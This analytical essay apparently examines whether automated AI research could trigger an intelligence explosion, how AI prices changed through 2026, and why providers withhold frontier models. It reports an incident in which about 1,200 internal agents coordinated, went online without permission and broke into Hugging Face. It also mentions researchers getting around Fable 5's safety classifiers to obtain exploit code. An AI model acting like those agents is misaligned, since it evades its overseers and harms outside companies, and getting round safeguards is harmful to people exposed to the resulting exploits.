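In the top row, capability improves without efficiency. AI learns to do almost everything, but the chips supply only as much labour as one extra team the size of the existing staff, so total research never more than doubles. Each new task that AI takes on draws chips away from its other tasks. In the left-hand column, efficiency improves without capability. The chips can do a thousand times as much work as the staff, but people still have to do half the tasks, so research goes less than six times as fast. However efficient AI becomes, research output cannot exceed (1/h)^(1/(1-σ)) times what people could do alone, where h is the share of tasks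 that only people can do and σ describes how easily one task can substitute for another. With Tadepalli's main value for σ, 0.61, the limit is 5.9 times if people must do half the tasks and about 370 times if they must do a tenth.

A software intelligence explosion therefore requires two things to happen each time cumulative research effort doubles:

- The efficiency of AI labour must more than double, so that its efficiency returns are above 1.
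- The ceiling imposed by human-only tasks must also more than double, so that capability returns are above 1.

Efficiency returns apply the same idea as r to the cost of running AI rather than training it. Eth and Davidson assume that AI has automated all research, whereas Tadepalli allows people to keep some of the work indefinitely, provided that their share shrinks fast enough.

To estimate efficiency returns, he divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. His central figures imply that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, and the ratio of their growth rates is 1.07. At that ratio, a doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and such a rise requires a factor above 2.

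Capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizons, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023 in the data he used. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to additional training compute. He then uses the spread of task lengths in METR's tests to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research that only people could still do. Together, these figures imply that doubling cumulative research raises the ceiling elevenfold, which gives capability returns of 3.45.

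Both estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. The reverse happened in 7%, and neither was fast enough in the remaining 7%. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of simulations.

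The 49% is the share of simulations that met both conditions when he drew the inputs from ranges chosen to span the published evidence. He does not treat it as the probability of an explosion, because different ranges would have given a different share. He also thinks that even if the model is right, the data cannot support a precise probability, because they are noisy and come from past rather than current AI development.

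By Tadepalli's estimates, capability returns rise to about 4.1 if time horizons now double every 3.6 months, but this barely affects the chance of an explosion because efficiency is usually the limit. Tadepalli's estimates also imply that learning the exact growth rate of time horizons, the best-known trend in AI forecasting, would remove almost none of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Learning the rate of efficiency progress, which is poorly measured, would remove 45% of that uncertainty, and learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

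Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency progress. Three suggest that efficiency grows between 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year. The fourth, by Gundlach and colleagues, suggests only about 9% a year, because it excludes improvements that help mainly in very large training runs. Leaving it out would raise efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.26, while relying on it alone would lower them to about 0.1. Only the highest of the four estimates concerns the cost of running AI, which is the relevant quantity for the model, and it comes from a small set of models over a short period. Tadepalli gives it half the weight, which seems reasonable, but 1.07 is too close to 1 to be persuasive either way.

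The capability estimate looks more reliable, though it depends on tasks with checkable answers. Only 15 of the tasks Tadepalli used took people more than four hours, so there is little data on the long projects that AI would automate last. Under his least favourable assumption about task lengths, capability returns would still be about 1.4. They would fall to about 0.5 if, in addition, tasks could not substitute for one another at all. If judgement improves much more slowly than coding, people's share of research will shrink more slowly than time horizons suggest.

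The model counts only the chips that run AI researchers, and leaves out the computing needed to train new AI models and run experiments. It may also understate the effect of AI with better research judgement than any person, because it treats better judgement as just another gain in efficiency.

### Would experiments run short of chips?

AI researchers usually test an idea by training models with and without it. During a software intelligence explosion, the number of automated researchers could grow a thousandfold while the supply of chips for experiments stayed the same. The researchers might then spend most of their time waiting for results.

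*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing, which describes how easily more of one makes up for less of the other. If it is zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, and extra researchers achieve nothing once the chips are fully in use. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of chips.

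They got both answers. Tadepalli reports an estimate of 2.58 when they counted all research computing, and -0.10, effectively zero, when they counted experiments at the scale of the leading models. The standard errors are 0.34 and 0.18, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The difference comes from what they chose to count, and more data of the same kind would not settle which choice is right.

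Suppose an experiment is informative only if it uses at least 1% as much computing as the company's largest training run. More efficient software makes both the experiment and the training run more powerful, but doesn't lower that 1% requirement. A company with enough computing for 100 such experiments a month can still run only 100, however many researchers it has. If small experiments instead stay informative as the leading models improve, each gain in efficiency means they need less computing, so the company can run more. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, conclude that an explosion looks impossible if informative experiments must grow with the largest training run, and that nobody yet knows whether they must.

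The main reply to the objection is that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at this. They could also find experiments that need less computing, or improve algorithms without experiments. But some of the most important improvements barely show up at small scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, helps much more when training uses a lot of computing than when it uses little. A company that relied on small tests could easily have undervalued it.

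METR's assessment offers modest support for the more optimistic view. If extra labour were already useless without extra chips, AI could hardly have caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace. But extra labour might help at today's ratio of labour to chips and stop helping once there is a thousand times as much labour. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of an eightfold speed-up already allows for this.

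*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR as finding no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic redacted details of the bottlenecks, among other things. The best evidence on this objection probably already exists, but only inside the companies.

### The case that an explosion is possible

Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that governments should prepare now for an intelligence explosion. As their first evidence that AI is quickly taking over AI research, they cite figures from Anthropic. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development with people giving only broad oversight, and by August it did 26% this way. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps growing at its recent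 rate, AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

The resulting workforce could number in the millions. OpenAI has enough chips to generate roughly ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens per task on AI research tasks that ran for up to a working day. At that rate, the chips could support about 20 million AI researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for anything from 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that AI as good as a human expert would need no more computing power than today's models, and that the company would use all these chips for research, leaving none for customers.

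They then consider whether such a large workforce could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r in three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the 1 needed for progress to accelerate. But two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. Like Eth and Davidson's first range, the estimates are also probably too high if the supply of chips is fixed. A separate estimate from computer chess is only 0.83.

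Chan and colleagues use the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate that full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The first doubling of software efficiency would take 4.5 months, and each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before.

This calculation optimistically assumes that doubling research labour speeds up progress about 2.6-fold, when parallel work would normally less than double the pace. With Davidson and Houlden's much lower estimate of the gains from parallel work, and everything else the same, a tenfold acceleration takes about six years. Software would improve by about twelve orders of magnitude in that time, if such a large improvement is possible, so this would still be a very fast takeoff by most standards.

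Two other constraints, limited training data and tasks that resist automation, matter more in some areas than others. The supply of internet text is likely to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress after 2028. Models can generate their own practice material in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but progress in a field like biology may depend on slow and expensive real-world experiments. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that automating other tasks fast enough could make up for those that resist automation, but they acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks those will be.

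They accept that AI's contribution has not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though they think it is probably getting close. They claim that an explosion is consistent with the evidence and would be dangerous enough to justify preparing for it. That seems right even if an explosion is not the most likely outcome. A continued rise by orders of magnitude over several years needs much weaker assumptions, because it would follow from recent trends in time horizons even if AI research stopped accelerating.

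METR's report has led some forecasters to expect faster progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who in 2021 argued against Yudkowsky's prediction of a sudden leap, now expects very rapid progress very soon. Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and wants developers to pause until they are much better at keeping them safe and secure.

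## Would a takeoff make AI cheap to use?

If capability rose by orders of magnitude, the abilities AI has today would probably become much cheaper, but the newest ones could cost more than any AI now on sale. The price of a given level of capability has already been falling several-fold a year, while the cost of getting the best available performance has been rising. Price lists don't show either trend directly, because providers charge by the token and customers care about the cost of a finished task.

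### How fast prices have fallen

In 2025, Epoch AI measured the constant-capability price on six standard tests for AI models (benchmarks). For each test, it took an earlier model's score as a threshold, found the cheapest models that had reached it since, and fitted a trend to their token prices. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell about 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 a small model called Phi 4 scored higher for 12 cents per million. For other thresholds, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year.

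Epoch AI warned that the fastest price falls were recent and might not last. Some of its trends also cover very short periods. For example, the price of matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the science questions fell 33-fold in under eight months, so the annual rate of more than 200-fold is extrapolated from less than a year of data.

Token prices also leave out how many tokens a model needs, and reasoning models need a great many because they write out long workings before they answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore calculated the cost of running a whole test. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price that any provider charged at the time, using archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. They dropped every model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one, and fitted this equation to the rest:

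log(cost of the test) = a + b × score + c × time

The score is expressed in log-odds, so an improvement from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. The number c is the rate at which cost changes over time for a given score.

On graduate-level science questions, cost fell 5.3-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5). On competition mathematics, it fell 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for software engineering was 4.7-fold, but it used only 13 data points and is compatible with no fall. Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold fall each year, far below Epoch AI's higher figures. They attribute the difference to counting tokens, using a later period and including many more models. They agree with Epoch AI that prices fall faster for high performance. In the top band of scores on the science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold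 in the bottom band.

Prices can fall because of better algorithms, better hardware or thinner profit margins, and a takeoff would affect these differently. To separate them, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can sell access to the same model, so none can charge much more than it costs to run. For these models, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 4.6-fold a year in science and 4.7-fold in mathematics. Chips of a given performance get about 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1.4. The remaining factor of about 3 is an estimate of progress in algorithms. Dividing the trend for all models by the trend for open-weight ones gives a rough measure of the effect of competition.

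| Source of the yearly fall in cost | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| Hardware | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Competition | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| All three multiplied together | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |

During a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips, better hardware would contribute little. Competition can lower a price only to the cost of supply, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues pointed out in earlier work. Any faster fall in price would therefore have to come from better algorithms. If algorithms improve 3.2-fold a year, a hundredfold gain takes about four years. If progress in running models efficiently sped up eightfold, which is Davidson and Houlden's median estimate for software as a whole, the same gain would take about six months.

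The estimate for algorithms is fairly imprecise, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for the science questions. It also depends on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models, not just the best-value ones, the yearly fall shrank to 1.2-fold, less than hardware alone should have produced. They suggest that developers of the other models had different goals, such as speed. That is plausible, and a customer looking for a bargain would ignore those models anyway.

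Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, depending on the test. The estimate uses only five to seven record-setting models per test, so the exact rates mean little, but the direction is clear. Costs can rise even as token prices fall. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many, the new record costs ten times as much. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on the ARC-AGI puzzles. With spending held fixed, scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast. Holding spending fixed made much less difference in mathematics and software engineering.

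### The prices of 2026

In the first half of 2026, the price of frontier models rose for the general public. Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Ships GPT-5.5 as Agentic AI Race Turns Into a Weekly Sprint* reports that GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens in April, roughly double the price of GPT-5.4 six weeks earlier. In June, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 for $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which was twice the price of its previous flagship, Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Behold Mythos!*. But Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Claude Mythos Preview, a model of similar ability that only selected partners could use, so the price fell for those partners.

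A third price also matters for long tasks. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps, has to take in everything that has happened so far at each step. Providers store this text in a processed form, called a cache, and charge a much lower cache-read price to reuse it.

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, reading 800 new tokens and writing 200 at each. Over the whole task it reads 40,000 new tokens and writes 10,000. At each step it also rereads everything from the earlier steps, which is 1,000 tokens at the second step, 2,000 at the third and 49,000 at the last, for a total of 1,225,000. At Fable 5's June prices, ignoring a small surcharge for storing the text, the new input costs $0.40, the output $0.50 and the rereading about $1.23. Rereading accounts for 96% of the tokens and 58% of the bill.

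Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, writes that cache reads make up 96% to 99% of a coding agent's token expenditure. He concludes that Anthropic's 75% cut to Fable's cache-read price in September made the model 70% to 75% cheaper to use. In the example above, the same cut saves 43%. The Free Press Journal reports savings of about 25% on typical work and up to 45% for heavy use of agents, which suggests that Woolf's 96% to 99% is cache reads' share of tokens, not of cost.

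The amount of rereading grows with the square of the number of steps. If the task took 500 steps instead of 50, the agent would reread about 125 million tokens, at a cost of $125, unless it summarised or dropped some of the older text. A model that can work for days may therefore be expensive to use even when its price per token looks low.

The table applies the 50-step task to some of the main prices of 2026, taken from the providers' own announcements and Woolf's timeline.

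| 2026 | Model | Input, per million tokens | Output | Cache read | 50-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 | $1.00 | $2.13 |
| June | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 | $6 | $0.10 | $0.22 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $25 | $0.50 | $1.06 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Luna after its price cut | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 | $0.04 |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $0.25 | $1.21 |
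| September | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $1.00 | $2.13 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 | $0.61 |
| September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.10 | $0.30 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.20 | $0.97 |

The price of a given level of capability fell quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) rates Opus 5.5 as equal to Fable 5.1 on most work. In the benchmark table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, Opus 5.5 is ahead of Fable 5.1 on 11 of the 12 scores given for both models. Fifteen weeks after Fable 5 came out, customers could buy a better model for less than a third of the cost per task. Woolf found GPT-6.1 Sol about as good as GPT-6 Astra, which had cost seven times as much per task when it came out less than a month earlier.

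TheFRONTIER price has fallen much less. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Fable 5 did in June, but still 60% more than Opus 4.8, the flagship before Fable 5. For some work, the more expensive model is much better. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of whether AI can complete freelance projects, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and the cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%. For most everyday work, though, Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5.

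The table assumes that every model takes the same number of steps, which is never quite true. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 cost 30% to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6, although their token prices were the same. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5's token prices are 20% below those of Opus 5, and that Anthropic expects typical work to cost 40% less because the model also needs fewer tokens. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), this saving applies at the default level of effort, a setting that controls how long the model works on a problem. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 costs more than Opus 5.

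In July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its smallest current model, by 80%, the largest cut of the year. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) states that Luna performs comparably to the best models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task. That would be a 17-fold fall in a year, faster than Gundlach and colleagues' average, though OpenAI chose the comparison.

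OpenAI's price cuts came partly from AI improving AI, as would happen on a larger scale in a takeoff. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the same family, rewrote some of the low-level code that runs on OpenAI's chips, which helped cut the cost of serving Sol by 20%. It also ran hundreds of experiments that made token generation over 15% more efficient. These gains are far too small to explain an 80% price cut.

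Competition probably explains some of the rest. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. Woolf points out that without the cut, Luna would have looked worse than one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. Only OpenAI knows how much of the 80% came from lower costs and how much from its profit margin. Efficiency gains can keep lowering prices for years after a company has no more margin to give up.

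List prices can also be temporary. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026) reported in October that Google had scheduled a price increase for Gemini 4 Argon on 1 December, when an introductory offer was due to end.

### Why spending rose as token prices fell

Vercel runs a service that passes developers' requests to many AI models. Woolf cites Vercel's data showing that the average cost of a token in October 2026 was 43.3% of its April level, yet total spending rose. Customers must therefore have bought more than 2.3 times as many tokens in October as in April.

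Lower prices make more tasks worth giving to AI, and better models can take on longer tasks, which use more tokens. Woolf attributes the rise in spending to models improving faster than their prices fall. The data cannot show how much each factor contributed, and spending through Vercel would also rise if Vercel gained customers. The average cost per token can also fall without any price cut if agents do more of the work and a growing share of tokens are cheap cache reads.

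Many customers respond to price when they choose a model. Willison (2026) cites billing data from Ramp, a company credit card provider with 70,000 business customers. In July, Fable 5 accounted for 8.0% of the spending in Ramp's breakdown and Opus 4.8 for 28.0%, even though Fable 5 was more capable. Fable 5 also cost twice as much per token, so customers probably used about seven times as many Opus 4.8 tokens. Willison thinks Fable's price made it less popular. Habit may also have played a part, since several older models kept a sizeable share too.

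Companies may not spend less on AI even if prices fall sharply, and they may keep using a cheaper model after a more capable one is released. For example, if a takeoff produced a model ten times as capable at ten times the price per task, many customers might reasonably stay with the old one.

### What happens when chips are scarce

Suppose that at the start of a software intelligence explosion, a task needs one hour on a chip and chips rent for $3 an hour. Software then becomes a hundred times as efficient, so the task needs 36 seconds. If chips still rent for $3 an hour, the task costs 3 cents.

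But the rent depends on what else people could do with the chips. If better software also lets a chip do new work worth $30 an hour, its owner has no reason to rent it out for less, and the old task costs 30 cents. If the new work is worth $300 an hour, the old task costs $3 again, despite the hundredfold gain in efficiency. In general, the price of an old task falls by a factor of the gain in efficiency divided by the rise in rent.

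The cost of human labour puts a rough limit on how far the rent for chips can rise. If one chip could do the work of a person who costs $100 an hour, customers might pay up to about $100 to rent it for an hour. The rent could stay near that level as long as there were too few chips to do all the work of this kind. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's chips could support about 20 million AI researchers, which is far fewer than the billions of people who work. The first AI able to replace experts might therefore sell for not much less than the experts charge, even if the electricity to run it cost very little. The task in the earlier example would then cost $1, which is a third of its original price, whereas the efficiency gain alone would have cut the price to a hundredth.

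AI companies would also want to use their chips for their own research. A company that expects another month of research to produce a much better model may value an hour of computing more than any customer does. It would then raise prices, limit use or sell only as much as it needs to keep its customers.

Providers already ration computing in milder ways. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it included the model in its subscription plans for only two weeks and planned to restore access when capacity allowed. It planned no such interruption for customers who paid by the token. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer fast modes that generate tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price, which lets customers in a hurry buy a larger share of the available computing.

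Even so, scarcity is unlikely to fully cancel out a large efficiency gain. After a hundredfold gain, the old tasks would need only 1% of the chips they used before. If a company moved 90% of those chips to research, the remaining 10% could still do ten times as much of the old work as before. The company would have to charge less to sell it all, and if customers' total spending on this work stayed the same, the price would fall to a tenth. The price would stay where it was only if better-paid uses took about 99% of the chips. This might happen for a while at a company whose research is going extraordinarily well, but it would be harder to sustain across an industry with many chip owners.

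New abilities may still be expensive, because they may need far more computing per task. Suppose software becomes a hundred times as efficient, chips rent for ten times as much, and a new kind of task takes a thousand times as much work as an old one that cost $3. The new task would cost $300. That may be excellent value if it replaces a month of an expert's time, but it's too expensive for everyone to use casually. Many ordinary consumers can use the best models today, but Gundlach and colleagues warn that if the cost of frontier performance keeps rising, access may become concentrated among people and organisations with large budgets.

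The high price of a new ability might not last. If efficiency doubled every month and rents stayed level, the $300 task would cost $30 after a little over three months. Customers would then see roughly the pattern of 2026, but much faster, with each ability expensive at first and cheap soon afterwards. Whether the savings reached them would depend partly on how many other companies could offer the same ability.

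### How far behind would cheap rivals be?

Much of the pressure on prices in 2026 came from companies with slightly weaker, much cheaper models. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the best low- and mid-priced options on the science questions were open-weight models, while closed models scored highest. They estimated that open-weight models usually lag closed ones by a few months to a year. A rival's cheaper model limits what the leader can charge only if customers are willing to use it instead.

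If a rival always reaches the leader's level six months late, and the leader's capability doubles every D months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(6/D). At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, that factor is about 3. If capability doubles every two weeks, the factor is about 8,000, because there are 13 doublings in six months.

| Time for the leader's capability to double | Leader's advantage over a rival three months behind | Leader's advantage over a rival six months behind |
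|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |
| 2 weeks | 91 times | 8,192 times |

A threefold gap in time horizons means the leader's model can do a 27-hour task and the rival's can do one of about eight and a half hours. A customer might well split the longer task into pieces and use the rival's model to save money. With an 8,000-fold gap, the rival's model can do an hour's work while the leader's can do a project that would take one person four years. The customer couldn't substitute the rival's model on that project at any discount, so the leader could charge almost as much as the customer's next best option would cost.

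The rival's customers would still benefit from the takeoff. In six months, they could buy roughly what the leader sells today, however far ahead the leader was by then. That could be enough for someone who wants help with a fixed task, such as preparing a standard set of accounts. The cheap imitation would fall far short only for customers who need the newest abilities, perhaps because their competitors have them.

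The calculation assumes that the lag stays at six months even as progress speeds up, as it would if the rival went through the same takeoff half a year later. The rival would then be as good at research as the leader had been at the same stage, but the gap would still grow to a factor of thousands before closing when the leader's progress slowed. If the rival instead stayed the same number of doublings behind, its lag would shrink from six months to about three weeks once capability was doubling every two weeks, and the leader would never be more than about three times ahead.

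Rivals' lag behind the leader would probably shrink somewhat during a takeoff, though not in proportion to the leader's progress. Imitation is usually easier than discovery, employees take ideas with them when they change jobs, and a rival could use whatever AI it had to speed up its own research. But it would still need chips and time to train its models, and the leader would have better automated researchers. Rivals also commonly catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic built Fable 5 to detect suspected attempts at distillation and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 also gives deliberately worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI. These measures may not work perfectly, but a leader could go further and delay the sale of its best model so that rivals couldn't distil it.

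The leader might also cut prices without waiting for imitators. Anthropic undercut Fable 5.1 with its own Opus 5.5 after only three weeks. But it had a close rival in OpenAI, which launched GPT-6 Sol the same day at half the price of Opus 5.5. Without a close rival, a company could keep the savings as profit or use the spare computing for research. Two leaders that stayed within about a doubling of each other could keep holding down each other's prices, but only while they had spare computing, since a company gains nothing by attracting customers it has no chips to serve.

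## Would providers release their best systems at once?

Providers would probably withhold their best systems for a while, as some already do. In 2026, Anthropic's staff had a much more capable model for fifteen weeks before the public could buy one as good, and most customers still can't use all of its abilities. Most customers can tolerate such a delay at today's pace of research. If AI research went ten times as fast, the same fifteen weeks would put them behind by almost three years of progress at today's pace.

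### Why a company might wait

Providers may wait because their best systems could be misused. A model that can find security flaws for a bank can also find them for a thief, and a company that sells to the public will struggle to tell the two apart. The company can test the model for longer, build filters or choose its customers, but all of these take time.

The company may also be short of chips. Demand for a new model is hard to predict, and the company can't use the same chip to serve customers and train the next model at the same time.

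A third reason is that a provider may gain more from using the system itself than from selling access to it. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use AI that can do AI research in-house first, so they could automate much of that research without outsiders noticing. Companies could also be tempted to keep a system for other kinds of research. Anthropic reports that its protein designers did parts of drug design about ten times as fast with its Mythos 5 model, and that the work produced strong drug candidates for 9 of the 14 proteins they targeted. A company with such a model might earn more from the medicines than from renting the model to other drug developers.

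An AI system can do harm even when a company only uses it in-house, and that danger can slow the company's own use of the system as well as its sale. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its work on models afterwards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*.

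The main pressure to release quickly is financial. A model that nobody can buy brings in no revenue, and customers may leave for a rival that offers a better one. Investors also watch releases. Axios reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, just before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, when many people expected Anthropic to file for a stock market listing. One investor called the timing "quite a flex". A company can lose business even if it releases a model with restrictions. The founder of a firm that directs requests to different models told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because its safeguards kept interrupting them.

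### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic first gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company was worried enough to spend 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems before letting staff use it widely. It was the company's first such review.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not put the model on general sale. Its staff had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws that software makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Anthropic offered the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain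 important software. Anthropic wanted them to repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

The blog post *Claude Mythos* compares this with OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI had only a general worry about what machine-written text might do, and GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. Anthropic, by contrast, had already found the flaws that attackers could use.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview although its safety policy did not require it to. The company attributes the decision "largely" to the model's cybersecurity skills, so there may have been other reasons. A chip shortage could have been one, since a shortage later led Anthropic to ration a model of similar ability, but the company has not said so.

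On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, while only vetted partners could use Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. The main difference was a set of classifiers on Fable 5, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. If one flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. In early data, more than 95% of sessions never triggered this switch. Anthropic considers Fable 5 effectively as good as Mythos 5 in those sessions.

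Anthropic could release the model this early partly because it accepted that its filters would block many harmless requests, including most of those about biology and chemistry. It planned to narrow the filters later. Outside testers and participants in a public bug bounty had not found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every jailbreak, so it tries to make them slow and expensive enough to catch.

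Fable 5 stayed on sale for three days. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

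Anthropic says the government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws and every model it tested could write the same code. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that applying this standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had a lot to lose from the order, so its judgement of the risk is hardly neutral. But it reports that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, which would have made the order hard for any company to anticipate.

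The government let some American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The company also promised government evaluators earlier access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, for testing before broad release. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result "a fragile truce".

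| Period in 2026 | Who could use a model of this ability | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February to 7 April | Anthropic's staff and, later, some partners | 42 days |
| 7 April to 9 June | Staff and the organisations in Project Glasswing | 63 days |
| 9 June to 12 June | Anyone, through Fable 5 | 3 days |
| 12 June to 1 July | No general sale | 19 days |

General sale began 63 days after the announcement of restricted access and 105 days after the first wide use by staff. Some partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when restricted access was announced, so the delay from the first outside use was somewhat more than 63 days. Because of the suspension, customers had to wait another 22 days for lasting access.

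These figures compare two different models, although Anthropic considers Mythos 5 comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. They show how long the public waited for that level of ability. By June, Anthropic's staff may already have been using something better.

### What most customers still cannot use

Some abilities are still not generally available. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, blocks or limits many requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In most of Anthropic's applications, Opus 4.8 answers requests that the cybersecurity safeguards flag, and Opus 5 answers those that the biology safeguards flag. So in December, a customer whose security question is flagged gets an answer from a model that was already on sale before June, while a vetted security team can use Mythos 5.2.

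Anthropic has relaxed these limits by making the filters more precise and widening the group of people it trusts. Axios reports that Fable 5.1 interrupted 85% fewer medical and biology requests, while some users saw about 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, and life scientists have a similar programme.

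Outside the restricted areas, the safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. A programmer or financial analyst can therefore use almost all of the model's capabilities, while an independent security researcher has to apply for access and wait for a decision. During a takeoff, the restricted areas could grow, because a more capable system would probably be dangerous in more ways.

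### Rationing by capacity

A system can be on general sale and still be hard to get. Anthropic had planned to let subscribers use Fable 5 for two weeks before charging them for each use, but the government's order cut off access after three days. When access returned in July, most subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, a deadline Anthropic later extended to 19 July.

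Anthropic then changed course and, from 20 July, included Fable 5 in its $100 and $200 monthly plans. Subscribers on the $20 plan got a one-time $100 credit and had to pay for each use after that. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argues that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol forced the change, since few people would pay $200 a month for a plan without the company's best model. He wonders whether Anthropic will have to train its next models more slowly to free up chips for customers.

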